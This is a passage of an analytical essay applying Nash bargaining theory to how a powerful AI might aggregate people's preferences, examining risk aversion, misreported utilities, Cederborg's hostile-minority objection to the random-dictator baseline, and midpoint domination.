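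Random dictatorship usually belongs to the remaining case, in which the agreement is certain but the fallback is risky. Li, Sun and colleagues, in *Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Uncertainty*, show that in this case a party's greater risk aversion always benefits its opponent, for two reasons. The more risk-averse party has less bargaining power, as in the 1981 result. Its fallback also has a lower certainty equivalent, so there is more to gain from a deal, and the opponent gets part of the increase.

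Their proof is for two parties whose utility curves have the same general shape, which excludes a party with linear utility facing one with square-root utility. But the Nash solution requires both parties to have the same ratio of gain to marginal utility, and this condition gives the same answer for any two curves. At any given share, a more risk-averse party has a higher ratio, both because its curve bends more and because its fallback is worth less. Its share therefore has to be smaller for the two ratios to be equal.

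An agreement about what a powerful AI should do would carry its own risks, since plans can fail. These risks could help cautious parties in the way Roth and Rothblum describe. But Li and colleagues find that this effect is most likely when the agreement is very risky and the fallback is not, and few fallbacks are as risky as a random draw in which the winner decides everything.

*Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) shows that the standard result depends heavily on a party's attitude to the worst outcomes. For any bargainer, it is possible to construct another who is more averse to every gamble except some that risk breakdown or something nearly as bad, yet who bargains harder against everyone. A party's bargaining strength therefore depends less on its general caution than on whether it would risk ending up with nothing. In a random draw among ten parties, each has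 a 90 per cent chance of that outcome.

Real negotiations may not always put cautious parties at a disadvantage in the way the computed bargain does, so a defender of the baseline can't assume that the bargain is only copying them. In Osborne's *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model*, two people make incompatible demands, and each waits for the other to concede while both lose money. More cautious people concede sooner. If potential opponents become more risk-averse, a person gains when everyone comes from the same population but loses when the two sides come from separate populations. Osborne concludes that the direction of the effect depends on how the negotiation works.

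### Dislike of risk, or wants that are soon satisfied?

It is odd that attitudes to risk affect a division that involves no risk. Volij and Winter discuss Roth's explanation, that real bargainers can't be sure what the other side will do and so might end without a deal. They object that Nash's model doesn't include the probability of this happening. A computed bargain doesn't carry this risk at all, because the program always returns an agreement.

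The square-root curve might describe someone who gets most of what they want from a small share and has no particular feelings about gambling, or someone who thinks twice as much is twice as good but hates to gamble. We can't tell which from the choices among lotteries that the curve is based on.

For moral theories, the second case may be common. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt define a theory's utilities by how it ranks gambles, a choice they call arguably the most natural. Suppose two theories both hold that the value of an outcome is the total happiness in it, but one also recommends caution about gambles. They agree on how good every sure outcome is, but the cautious theory has a curved utility function and gets a smaller share of the resources.

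Volij and Winter separate dislike of risk from the declining value of extra money, using a theory of choice developed by the economist Menahem Yaari. In this theory, the value of money is proportional to its amount, and a cautious person gives less weight to the chance of winning it. Volij and Winter show that when the baseline gives both parties nothing, the Nash division between two risk-averse parties doesn't depend on how risk-averse they are.

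The random-dictator baseline still favours parties that tolerate risk. Suppose the cautious half of the parties treat a chance p of the whole resource as if it were worth p², but value every extra bit of the resource equally. Their certainty equivalents are 1/n², as before. The Nash solution now gives every party the same gain over its certainty equivalent, so the whole difference in shares comes from how the parties value the random draw. With two parties, the shares are 0.625 and 0.375. With ten, they are 0.145 and 0.055, so each party that doesn't mind risk gets 2.6 times as much as each cautious one. This ratio approaches 3 as the number of parties grows.

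I can't see why dislike of risk should reduce anyone's share of the future. In a real negotiation, a cautious person accepts less in return for safety. In the computed bargain, cautious parties accept less to avoid a random draw that nobody intends to hold, and what they give up goes to parties that wouldn't have minded the draw.

A defender could reply that the cautious parties still do better than they would in the draw. In the ten-party example with square-root utilities, each square-root party's utility rises from 0.10 to 0.22, while each linear party's rises only from 0.10 to 0.15. That is a good answer to a party that claims the bargain has harmed it, but it doesn't explain why the draw should be the baseline. Equal division would give the linear parties the same utility as the draw, so their claim to more than an equal share rests on using the draw as the baseline.

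A better argument for giving less to parties whose wants are soon satisfied is that the resource might do more good elsewhere. We can test this with relative utilitarianism, which adds up utilities on 0-to-1 scales, if we accept its way of comparing people. A little more adds more to a square-root party's utility than to a linear party's until the square-root party has a quarter of the total. With two parties, the rule therefore gives the square-root party a quarter, which is less than it gets from bargaining. With four parties, everyone gets a quarter. With eight or more, the square-root parties get everything, because sharing it among them leaves none with more than a quarter.

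So this argument works against the square-root parties when there are few claimants and in their favour when there are many. But the penalty from the random-dictator baseline grows with the number of claimants. In a group large enough to include all of humanity, small shares do the most for parties with modest wants, and the draw also counts most heavily against them.

### Posing as a gambler

If tolerance for risk increases a party's share, parties have a reason to exaggerate it. Suppose one of the five square-root parties in the group of ten successfully passes itself off as linear. Its share rises from 4.8 per cent to 14 per cent. The four honest square-root parties drop to 4 per cent each, and the five original linear parties drop from 15.2 per cent to 14 per cent each.

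Economists studied this incentive around the time of the 1981 result. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) analysed a game in which two people choose which utility functions to report, and a bargaining solution divides goods between them based on those reports. Gómez explains what happens when there is a single good, a baseline where neither person gets anything, and a rule that people may report only risk-averse or linear utilities. Each person does best to claim linear utility, whatever the other does, so they get equal shares.

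A cautious party that claims linear utility to get an equal share can end up worse off than if it had been honest. If every party claims to be linear, the draw and equal division have the same Nash product, so a program that treats the claims as true might hold the draw. A party with square-root utility would then face a coin toss worth only as much to it as a certain 25 per cent, when it could have had a certain 37 per cent by being honest with a linear opponent. The programmer could remove this risk by always choosing the sure division in such cases, but that would also remove a good reason to be honest.

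If parties can also claim to be risk-loving, the outcome is much harder to predict. Gómez studies a game in which two people report any utilities they like, and a coin toss gives everything to one of them if their claims are incompatible. Any efficient division that both prefer to the coin toss can then be an equilibrium, meaning that neither person gains by changing only their own claim. In an example where one person has linear utility and the other is more cautious, the cautious person can get anywhere from a quarter to half of the total. Whoever can commit to a claim first has the advantage.

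A party can also lose by exaggerating its tolerance for risk too much. Suppose the random-dictator point is the baseline, one party's utility is linear in its share x of the resource, and the other party honestly reports a utility equal to the square root of its own share. If the linear party is also honest, it gets 63 per cent of the resource. If it claims a utility of x^1.3, which is slightly risk-loving, it gets 67 per cent. If it claims x², the Nash solution becomes a lottery that gives it eight ninths of the resource with a probability of 69 per cent and nothing otherwise. Its average share is then 61 per cent, which is less than it gets by being honest.

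Yudkowsky's AI would model people's minds instead of asking them how much risk they tolerate. A good enough model would reveal ordinary lying, such as a cautious person claiming to tolerate risk, provided that people's minds contain a definite answer.

People may not have attitudes to risk that are precise enough to calculate this baseline. A person who turns down a bet may dislike risk or may be pessimistic about the odds. How much someone values the random draw for dictator also depends on their preferences about a one-in-eight-billion chance of controlling everything, and nobody has ever had to form such preferences.

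Small differences in risk tolerance matter a great deal at that scale. Suppose half of eight billion people have linear utility and the other half have a utility of x^0.9. The second group is barely cautious, since its members would accept 46 per cent of everything for certain in place of a coin toss for all of it. With a baseline of nothing, the linear people would each get 11 per cent more than the others. With random dictatorship as the baseline, they would each get 2.8 times as much, because the slightly cautious value a one-in-eight-billion chance of everything at only 8 per cent of an equal share. An AI that misjudged someone's exponent by 0.1 could therefore cut that person's share by almost two thirds.

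Even a perfect reading of people's values wouldn't entirely remove the incentive, because people can change them. A movement that expected this bargain would do better if its members really came to want unlimited amounts of something and stopped minding risk, and it could raise its children to have those values. A programmer could discourage this by using people's values from before the rule was announced.

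## Can a small hostile minority exploit the baseline?

A party can also get a better bargain under a random-dictator disagreement point by wishing the others harm. If it would do something terrible after winning the draw, the others expect a worse outcome without a deal, so they will give up more to avoid the draw.

### Paying to avoid the worst

Thomas Cederborg, who studies which goals would be dangerous to give a powerful AI, raised this objection in 2023 in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. He criticized the parliamentary version of CEV, in which delegates for billions of people negotiate as if a lottery will settle the vote. They vote once, on which successor AI to build. He assumes that each delegate represents its person perfectly, so the problem doesn't come from an AI misreading anyone.

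A tiny group of fanatics thinks that everyone else is a heretic who deserves to suffer as much as possible. This is a sincere moral view, like the belief that heretics deserve eternal torture in hell. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If there is no deal, the fanatics' delegates vote for the maximum punishment, because they believe that even a few votes give it some chance.
2. The heretics' delegates believe this too, so they see a small chance of the maximum punishment.
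3. If the maximum punishment is bad enough, the heretics would rather have a lesser punishment for certain than take that chance.
4. The fanatics would also rather have the lesser punishment for certain than a small chance of the maximum.
5. Nearly everyone therefore votes for the lesser punishment, and it wins.

The lesser punishment can still be atrocious. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designed so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible. It then subjects each mind to the most horrific treatment the heretic can comprehend, for 10¹⁵ subjective years. The only limit is that the AI must be able to think of something far worse.

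In the parliament, the heretics make concessions to avoid the maximum punishment, which couldn't happen because it would lose any honest count of the votes. Replacing the vote with a bargaining formula removes the deception, but the heretics still have reason to concede because the random-dictator point includes the small chance that a fanatic is picked as dictator.

But steps 3 and 4 show only that both sides prefer the lesser punishment to no deal. The fanatics might also settle for a small chance of the lesser punishment, which the heretics would like much better. We need a theory of bargaining to know which deal they would reach.

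### Heaven, Hell and nothing

Yudkowsky accepted the objection in his 2023 note on Arbital. He uses the term "spoilants" for people who sincerely want to invert other people's utility functions, or who want something else that happens to have the same effect. They are powerful if making people's lives terrible is much easier than making them wonderful, so that resources worth at most +1 to someone when used well can produce −100 when used against them.

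In his example, 1 per cent of people want to create Hell for everyone but themselves, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good, compared with nothing. If everybody else agrees on Heaven, the draw is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to each of them. Since nothing is worth 0, the 99 per cent would be slightly better off handing over all the resources and getting nothing. Yudkowsky concludes that the trolls could "steal the entire future", and that this is more than enough reason not to start from random dictatorship. He adds that anyone who can't reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

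### What the Nash solution gives the fanatics

Suppose the fanatics all want the same thing and have a share p of the total weight. Everyone else also agrees, and has the remaining 1 − p. The utilities are:

| | No punishment | Lesser punishment | Maximum punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanatics | 0 | k | 1 |
| Everyone else | 1 | −L | −M |

The draw leads to the maximum punishment with probability p and to no punishment otherwise. Its expected utility is p for the fanatics and 1 − p(1 + M) for the others.

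One possible deal gives a chance q of the lesser punishment and otherwise no punishment. The fanatics value this deal at qk, so they will accept it only if q is at least p/k. Compared with no punishment, the others lose q(1 + L) under the deal and p(1 + M) under the draw, so they will accept the deal only if q is at most p(1 + M)/(1 + L). A deal can benefit both sides if the upper limit on q is above the lower one.

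Between those limits, one side's gain falls in a straight line as the other's rises. The weighted Nash solution therefore gives the fanatics a fraction p of the distance from the lower limit to the upper one:

q = p(1 − p)/k + p²(1 + M)/(1 + L)

If this is more than 1, the fanatics get the lesser punishment for certain. If a small minority prefers that certainty to the draw, the solution goes no further towards the maximum. We can check the formula by maximising the product directly. The best q satisfies pk/(qk − p) = (1 − p)(1 + L)/(p(1 + M) − q(1 + L)), and solving for q gives the same result.

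In Yudkowsky's example, p is 0.01 and M is 100. Let the "lesser punishment" be that the fanatics take all the resources and leave everyone else with nothing, so L is 0. Yudkowsky doesn't specify how much the fanatics would value this compared with creating Hell. If they value it half as much, k is 0.5 and

q = 0.0198 + 0.0101 = 0.0299

The fanatics therefore get about a 3 per cent chance of taking everything. The others' expected utility is 0.97, compared with −0.01 from the draw. "Steal the entire future" describes what the fanatics could demand with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Nash bargaining gives the fanatics much less, because the others have 99 per cent of the weight and would gain a lot from a deal that concedes less.

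The answer changes as the maximum punishment gets worse. The table shows the chance of the lesser punishment, with p fixed at 0.01, k at 0.5 and L at 0.

| M | Most the others would accept | Nash solution, weighted exponents | Nash solution, equal exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 11% | 2.1% | 6.5% |
| 100 | Certain | 3% | 51.5% |
| 1,000 | Certain | 12% | Certain |
| 10,000 | Certain | Certain | Certain |

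With weighted exponents, the lesser punishment becomes certain when M reaches about 9,800, and Cederborg's conclusion then holds under Nash bargaining too. In general, the others would accept a guaranteed lesser punishment once the maximum is 1/p times as bad for them, which is 100 times for a minority of 1 per cent. Under the Nash solution, the lesser punishment becomes certain only when the maximum is nearly 1/p² times as bad for them, or almost 10,000 times.

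In the last column, the fanatics and everyone else are two parties with equal exponents, although the fanatics still have only a 1 per cent chance of winning the draw. When M is 100, the fanatics then get more than half of what they could demand. Using the weights twice, which a programmer might think unfair to small parties, also protects everyone else from small hostile ones.

Hostile parties don't need to threaten such extreme punishments if they make up a larger share of the group. One commenter on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* suggested a case with five people, one of them a sadist, and two goods, cake and spanking. If p is 0.2, k is 0.5, L is 0 and M is only 4, the draw is worth 0 to the other four. The Nash solution, with weights in both places, then gives the sadist a 52 per cent chance of the lesser punishment, which here might mean taking all the cake.

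These figures depend on measuring gains relative to the draw. If the disagreement point were 0 for everyone, the chance of the lesser punishment would be p/(1 + L), which is 1 per cent in Yudkowsky's example, however bad Hell is. If the fanatics demanded a harsher lesser punishment, its chance would fall, and the others' expected loss would stay the same.

### Stubbornness and mild malice

So far, the fanatics have valued taking everything half as much as creating Hell (k = 0.5). Fanatics who care less about resources do better. With M still at 100, their chance of taking everything rises to about 11 per cent if k is 0.1 and 50 per cent if k is 0.02. If k is 0.01, they get everything for certain, because anything less would be worth less to them than a 1 per cent chance of creating Hell, and the others are still slightly better off with nothing than with the draw.

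Yudkowsky's conclusion is therefore true for fanatics who are hard enough to buy off. We can't say whether 1 per cent of the population would get 3 per cent of the future or all of it without knowing how much they care about resources compared with revenge.

Even people who mostly want resources could gain from a mild preference for cruelty. Suppose 1 per cent of people want everything for themselves but have no wish to hurt anyone. The Nash solution gives them a 1 per cent chance of taking everything. Now suppose they would slightly prefer to torture everyone else as well, so that taking everything without torture is worth 0.99 to them. If M is 1,000, their chance of taking everything rises to 11 per cent. The part of the formula that contains M doesn't contain k, so a mild preference for cruelty lowers the others' disagreement payoff as much as an intense one.

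In the comments, Cederborg describes a case in which Steve wants everyone else to suffer but will drop the demand in return for a bonus, such as extra influence over distant galaxies. Nobody ends up hurt, but the more severe the punishment Steve wants, the larger his bonus.

He also describes a deal in which the fanatics agree to spare the half of the heretics who are willing to convert, in return for their votes to punish the other half. If fanatics are 1 per cent of the population and willing converts are 49.5 per cent, this coalition has a majority in the parliament. Here Nash bargaining protects the heretics who refuse to convert better than voting does, because it must leave them at least as well off as they would be under the draw. Since a fanatic has a 1 per cent chance of winning the draw, a punishment imposed with certainty could be at most a hundredth as bad for them as the maximum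 punishment.

### Sincere wishes and threats

A party gains nothing from this baseline by threatening harm it doesn't want to carry out. Suppose Ben prefers to farm the land in peace, but announces that he'll poison it unless Ana gives him more. If he won the draw, he would farm the land, because that is his favourite outcome. The formula uses that choice, so his threat doesn't change anyone's disagreement payoff.

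This is an advantage over a negotiation in which people can commit to carrying out threats. But it also means that a ban on blackmail, which Bostrom wanted for his parliament, wouldn't stop the fanatics, because they aren't threatening to do something they would rather avoid. The baseline assigns a probability to their favourite outcome, which others dread.

Yudkowsky's definition also covers parties whose aims conflict with other people's by accident rather than out of hatred. A party might want to fill the universe with creatures that suffer terribly, because it finds them beautiful and doesn't care how they feel. It would have the same leverage over people who care about suffering as a party that wanted to create them out of spite.

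In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, a 2025 follow-up, Cederborg argues that the random-dictator baseline is much safer in bargains among moral theories than in bargains among people. A theory could in principle demand that another theory suffer, but it would be surprising if someone trying to resolve moral uncertainty gave any credence to such a theory. Among billions of people, some are certain to want to hurt others.

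That is a good reason to expect less malice among theories, but they can still oppose each other by accident, as Jane's two theories about births did. In her case, neither theory could harm the other much more than it could help it. But a theory with very little credence could have considerable influence if its favourite outcome were a hundred times as bad, by another theory's standards, as the best outcome was good.

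### How much worse can the maximum be?

One commenter on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* compared the argument to Pascal's mugging, in which someone extracts money by promising an astronomical reward that has only a tiny chance of being paid. The commenter argued that if people's utilities are bounded, the lesser and maximum punishments are about equally bad, so the heretics have no reason to accept the lesser one to avoid the maximum.

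Cederborg replied that this name doesn't fit a group of one in a hundred people, or even one in a thousand. He conceded that the heretics would refuse the deal if the lesser punishment was already close to the worst possible. He doubted it would be, because the lesser punishment is limited to treatment the heretic can comprehend, while a very clever AI would design the worst punishment to horrify that particular person.

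Bounded utilities limit how harsh the lesser punishment can be, but they don't prevent a deal, because the fanatics can always ask for something milder. For a minority of 1 per cent with k at 0.5, the Nash solution makes the lesser punishment certain only if it lowers the others' utility by at most about a ten-thousandth of the difference between no punishment and the maximum. If the maximum is horrific enough, even that loss could mean losing everything good about the future.

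An AI would also have to estimate M, again from preferences that people may never have formed, and the number matters much more here than in most decisions. For example, people can agree that the AI shouldn't torture anyone without knowing exactly how bad the worst possible torture is.

### Would reflection make the fanatics disappear?

The fanatics might change their minds during the reflection that CEV requires. A commenter on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* guessed that no human would remain such a fanatic after reflection, because people who call for eternal torture are confused. The commenter also thought that true fanatics were too rare to have much influence, and that minds designed for well-being, unlike evolved minds, might be capable of about as much happiness as suffering.

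Under the weighted Nash solution, being rare does limit what the fanatics can gain. Their bonus from making the maximum punishment worse grows with p², so a group a tenth the size gets a hundredth of the bonus. With one fanatic among eight billion people and k = 0.5, the lesser punishment would be certain only if the maximum one were about 6 × 10¹⁹ times as bad for the others. As before, a fanatic who was harder to buy off could do much better.

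It would also help if Hell were no worse than Heaven is good. When M is 1 in the table, the deal gives the fanatics no more than the draw was already worth to them. But this may not hold, because the parties to the bargain are people alive today, whose minds evolved, and the AI could make them the victims.

Learning more does not always make people kinder. Cederborg describes two animal rights activists, Todd and Jeff, who both say they oppose all suffering. Todd means it, but Jeff mostly wants people to have the right morals, and he assumes they would stop eating meat if they knew about factory farming. When he learns that many people would still eat it even if they were fully informed and had reflected on it, he decides they deserve punishment. His earlier tolerance rested on a factual mistake, and correcting it makes him more hostile.

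In an ordinary political argument, nobody can tell Todd from Jeff, so it is reasonable to treat both as sincere opponents of suffering. An AI that reads their values could tell them apart, but if bargaining started from random dictatorship, Jeff would then have more influence than Todd.

A programmer could design the process of reflection so that it always removes cruelty. But then it would no longer be a neutral way to find out what people would want. The programmer would have decided what the answer can't include, and would be hiding that decision in the model of each person's mind.

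### Ignoring hostile preferences

If some answers are off limits, it may be better to rule them out explicitly. Cederborg proposes that the AI take a preference about any member of the group into account only if it counts as concern for that person's well-being or that person would approve of the AI considering it. The fanatics still get a vote, but their wish to punish heretics no longer counts, so the heretics don't have to make concessions to avoid punishment.

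The formula needs adjusting to work with this rule. If the fanatics cared only about punishing heretics, every outcome is now worth the same to them. Their gain is always zero, so the Nash product is zero for every outcome and can't rank them. The programmer has to leave the fanatics out of the product, and also has to assume that if a fanatic who is now indifferent between punishing people and leaving them alone is drawn, he would leave them alone.

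The rule favors some values over others, even though it treats all people alike. Someone who believes murderers deserve prison has a preference about murderers that most of them wouldn't approve of. We could instead count this preference as concern for future victims. But a fanatic might then claim that punishing heretics protects the faithful from temptation, so somebody has to decide which of these descriptions is right.

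The same difficulty arises with Yudkowsky's vegan, who wants farmers to stop hurting animals. This preference concerns both farmers, who may object, and animals, who aren't parties to the bargain. "Concern for well-being" is also hard to interpret, because an inquisitor might sincerely believe that pain is good for a heretic's soul. Extrapolation can correct a mistake about whether people have souls, but it may not resolve a disagreement about what makes a life go well.

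The protection also has a gap. The rule covers only preferences about people in the group, so it would ignore a fanatic's wish to torture new minds as a way of hurting Steve. A wish to create and torture new minds for its own sake isn't about anyone in the group, so it would count in full. If Steve cares about those minds, he still has a reason to make concessions to the person who wants this, which gives that person leverage. Cederborg calls influence over preferences about oneself necessary but far from sufficient for a safe design.

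Extending the rule to every mind the AI might create would close this gap, but applying it would require knowing what a mind that doesn't exist yet would approve of. An AI could design minds that approve of their own torture. Ruling that out would require some view about which lives are worth creating.

Excluding the fanatics would be simpler. The commenter who expects reflection to remove them asked why a designer shouldn't do this and aim directly at what is good. The commenter also saw that people may fight over an AI whose designers have decided whose values count, although fanatics are unpopular enough that leaving them out might cause little trouble. Cederborg answered that the problem isn't limited to religious fanatics. The remaining member who most wants to hurt others would still get the largest bonus. An exclusion rule would therefore need a threshold for hostility, and the threshold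 would have to be very low, since mild malice has the same effect on the others' payoff as intense hatred.

### Limiting what the winner can do

The programmer could instead leave everyone's preferences alone and restrict the outcomes. Another commenter on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* proposed that no entity should have to stay in a world without its consent, and that suicide should always be possible. If this worked, the draw could never be much worse for a person than nothing, at least in terms of their own suffering. In Yudkowsky's example, M would fall from 100 to about 0, and the draw would be worth 0.99 to everyone else. Cederborg replied that the AI could still carry out the lesser punishment after the heretics were gone. That seems true if the right to leave covers only existing people. Extending it to new minds would remove much more of the threat,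 unless the AI designed victims who wanted to stay. A strict right to leave would also rule out prisons, which many people would want for at least some offenders.

A broader restriction lets a winner choose only Pareto improvements, which make somebody better off and nobody worse off, usually compared with a world without the AI. Nobody could then choose Hell, because it would make its victims worse off. The winner of Salamanca's conditional draw is restricted in much the same way.

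*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* rejects this idea because, in a large enough group, anything a powerful AI does will make things worse for someone. If so, no options remain. For example, one person might think that any AI that lets heretics go unpunished is worse than no AI. If a single heretic objects to being punished, nothing the AI does will satisfy both of them. The same problem can arise without hostility if two people each insist that the AI rebuild the same ruined temple in a different style, and both prefer no AI to one that gets it wrong.

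Cederborg states this as a certainty, but it depends on whether people will accept compensation. A fanatic who hates seeing heretics prosper might still welcome an AI that makes the fanatic rich. Among eight billion people, though, one person who refused every offer would be enough to make the claim true.

Even when compensation works, it rewards spite. Suppose each unit of resources that goes to a heretic bothers a fanatic as much as losing a unit. If nine heretics get one unit each, the fanatic needs at least nine units to be no worse off. The fanatic can't use the AI to hurt anyone, but still ends up with at least half the resources. A programmer could stop spite from counting as an objection, but this would again mean deciding which preferences are legitimate.

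The last option is to drop the lottery, as Yudkowsky recommends. Cederborg agrees that this would stop a tiny minority from dominating the parliament, but points out that it would bring back the tyranny of the majority. Suppose 51 per cent of people slightly prefer that the AI hurt the other 49 per cent. Under ordinary majority voting the AI would do so, however strongly the minority objected.

This dilemma applies to voting rather than to bargaining in general. The Nash solution can use a disagreement point other than random dictatorship without giving the majority everything. In the simplest case, the AI either hurts the minority or leaves it alone. Hurting the minority is worth 1 to the majority and −100 to the minority, and leaving it alone is worth 0 to the majority and 1 to the minority. If the disagreement point is 0 for both, the weighted Nash solution gives about a 0.5 per cent chance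 that the AI hurts the minority. If the disagreement point is random dictatorship, neither side can gain without the other losing, so the chance stays at 51 per cent.

But the programmer would have to choose which outcome counts as 0 for each party. In this example, 0 for the minority means being left with nothing, while 0 for the majority means not getting to hurt anyone. Random dictatorship spares the programmer that choice because the parties' own favourite outcomes determine the disagreement point.

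## Should random dictatorship be the starting point or only a minimum guarantee?

So far the programmer has used the draw as the starting point, measuring each party's gains from what the draw is worth to it. The programmer could instead use the draw only as a minimum, guaranteeing every party at least that much but measuring gains from a different starting point. With equal weights and the farming method worth 70 to both Ana and Ben, each is guaranteed 50. That rules out leaving all the land wild, but the programmer still needs a way to choose among the outcomes worth at least 50 to both. Much of the trouble with risk and hostility comes from measuring gains from the draw, so using it only as a minimum may be safer.

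### Midpoint domination

Economists have studied this guarantee since 1981, when Joel Sobel made it a requirement on bargaining rules in his paper on misreported utilities. Suppose two parties have a disagreement point of (0, 0), and a coin toss decides which of them takes as much as possible without pushing the other below 0. Their expected utilities lie halfway between the two possible results. A bargaining rule satisfies midpoint domination if it never gives either party less than its expected utility from the toss. With n parties, each must get at least one nth of the most it could gain.

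The winner of this toss has less power than the dictators discussed so far, who could leave the others as badly off as they liked. For now, we assume that a dictator would leave everyone else exactly at the disagreement point, so this difference in power doesn't change the outcome.

de Clippel (2004), in *An Axiomatization of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, treats the toss as a natural reference point for parties with equal bargaining power. On this view its only fault is waste. Both parties can often do better than the toss, and most bargaining rules are ways of dividing what it leaves over.

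Hervé Moulin proved in 1983 that the Nash solution is the only rule that satisfies both midpoint domination and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Midpoint domination, the guarantee that each party does at least as well as it would expect to from a coin toss over who decides, can thus replace three of Nash's four axioms (Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance). Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, calls this probably the simplest and most elegant derivation of the Nash solution. Anbarci and Sun (2012), in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, extended it to two parties with unequal chances. If Ana has an 80 per cent chance of winning the draw, the only rule that satisfies both the corresponding guarantee and independence is the weighted Nash solution with weights of 80 and 20 per cent. The odds of the draw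 determine the exponents, and the draw need not enter the calculation in any other way.

De Clippel's own theorem replaces independence with a condition called disagreement point convexity. If the parties' fallback moves part of the way along the straight line towards the agreement a rule recommends, the rule must still recommend that agreement. Anbarci and Sun point out in *Robustness of intermediate agreements and bargaining solutions* that real negotiators often settle things gradually, with each intermediate agreement becoming the fallback for the next round. The Nash solution is the only rule that satisfies both this condition and midpoint domination, although with three or more parties the proof needs a frontier without sharp corners.

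### Why the Nash solution keeps the promise

This follows from Nash's proof, which scales utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0), the Nash solution is (1, 1) and no feasible outcome has utilities that add up to more than 2. A winner who has to leave the other party with at least 0 can therefore get at most 2, so the Nash solution gives each party at least half of what it could get by winning. With n parties, the total is at most n, so the Nash solution gives each party at least one nth of what it could get by winning.

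Moulin's theorem follows much as Nash's did. If every outcome with a total of at most 2 and nobody below 0 were available, the toss would be worth (1, 1), which is on the frontier, so any rule that meets the guarantee would have to choose it. By independence, the rule must still choose (1, 1) when some of the other outcomes aren't feasible.

A programmer who wants everyone to do at least as well as in the draw therefore doesn't have to start from the draw. If a dictator would leave the others at some fixed baseline, the weighted Nash solution from that baseline gives everyone at least as much as they would expect from the draw, without a separate rule requiring it. This is why Ana ended with exactly 80 when she had 80 per cent of the weight and the program measured gains from the worst-outcomes point.

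The promise also holds under Nash bargaining from zero when parties differ in their attitudes to risk. In the group of five linear and five square-root parties, the draw is worth 0.1 to each party, while Nash bargaining from zero is worth 0.13 to each linear party and 0.26 to each square-root party. Starting from the draw gives the linear parties larger shares, but the promise doesn't justify this, because bargaining from zero already meets it.

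Starting from the draw adds a second guarantee to the minimum one. Nash bargaining from the random-dictator point gives each party the value of the draw plus at least one nth of the most it could still gain. With one linear and one square-root party, the draw is worth 0.5 to each. From there the linear party could rise to 0.75 and the square-root party to 0.707, so they must end with at least 0.625 and 0.604. Bargaining from zero gives the square-root party 0.577, which meets the first guarantee but not the second. Anyone who wants the draw as a starting point has to explain why the parties are entitled to the second guarantee, which amounts to another draw over the remaining gains.

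### Generous winners and cruel ones

The guarantee can fail when a dictator's choice would give the others payoffs that differ from the baseline. Suppose someone finds a wild crop that Ben can harvest without disturbing anything. Leaving all the land wild is now worth 100 to Ana and 65 to Ben, while farming it all is still worth 0 to her and 100 to him. If Ana won the draw, she would leave the land wild and let Ben harvest the crop, so the draw is worth 50 to her and 82.5 to him. The Nash solution from a baseline of (0, 0) leaves all the land wild, which gives Ben only 65. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it assumes that Ben gets nothing when Ana wins.

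De Clippel gives a simpler example of the same failure. The possible utility pairs are (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) and all mixtures of them. The Nash solution from (0, 0) is (1, 1), which gives the first party less than the toss does. The toss is worth 1.5 to the first party and 0.5 to the second, because (1, 1) is also the second party's favourite outcome. To exclude such cases, the theorem assumes that whenever a party has more than its disagreement payoff, the others could gain at its expense.

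In the crop example, making the draw a floor instead of a starting point doesn't help Ana. The random-dictator point, (50, 82.5), is on the Pareto frontier, so it is the outcome either way. Ana gets 50, down from 70 before anyone found the crop, again because her ideal suits Ben. A programmer who finds this perverse can avoid it only by letting Ben get less than the draw would give him.

Leaving some people with less than the draw is worth to them is easier to welcome when they would use a win cruelly. Suppose again that Yudkowsky's 1 per cent who want to create Hell value taking all the resources half as much as creating Hell. The draw is worth 0.01 to them. Nash bargaining from a baseline of 0 for everyone gives them a 1 per cent chance of taking all the resources, which is worth 0.005 to them.

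The programmer could use the draw as a floor while still measuring gains from 0. The fanatics' chance of taking everything then rises to 2 per cent, compared with 3 per cent if the draw is the starting point. The gap widens as Hell gets worse. If Hell is 10,000 times as bad as Heaven is good, fanatics who bargain from the draw are certain to take everything, but with the floor their chance is still 2 per cent. The floor depends on what the draw is worth to the fanatics themselves, so they gain nothing by making their favourite outcome more horrible for others.

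People who want Hell can still gain by being hard to satisfy with anything else. If they value Hell a hundred times as much as taking everything, a programmer who honors the minimum guarantee has to give them everything, just as when random dictatorship is the starting point.

Economists avoid this by forbidding the winner to push the others below 0. The most a fanatic can then do is take everything, and a 1 per cent chance of doing so is worth 0.005, the same as the Nash solution from 0 provides. But the programmer again has to decide what counts as 0 for each party.

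### Other rules that keep it

If we want random dictatorship only as a minimum guarantee, we could use a rule other than the Nash bargaining solution. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rule based on the most each party could gain while the others stayed at or above the disagreement point. It gives every party the same fraction of that maximum gain, and makes the fraction as large as possible. With n parties, the fraction can't be smaller than one nth, because picking a party at random and letting it choose, as long as no one else falls below the disagreement point, would already give everyone an expected gain of at least one nth of their maximum.

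Their rule answers a complaint about Nash's. Before anyone found the crop, the Nash solution from (0, 0) gave Ben 70. The crop improves what he can have at almost every level of Ana's utility and lowers it at none, yet the Nash solution now gives him 65. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, both parties rise from 70 to 74. Rachmilevitch explains that, among two-party rules that satisfy Nash's other three axioms, only Nash's satisfies independence, and only Kalai and Smorodinsky's guarantees that an expansion in a party's favour never hurts that party.

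Howard Raiffa's discrete solution, which dates from the early 1950s, repeats the random draw. The parties treat the midpoint as a provisional agreement, then imagine another toss in which the winner can't leave the loser worse off than under that agreement. The new midpoint becomes the next provisional agreement, and the process repeats until it reaches the frontier. If one party has linear utility and the other has square-root utility, their utilities go from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.625, 0.604) and then settle at about (0.630, 0.608). Nash bargaining from the random-dictator point gives nearly the same result, because the stretch of frontier that remains after one toss is almost straight, and on a straight frontier the Nash solution is the midpoint.

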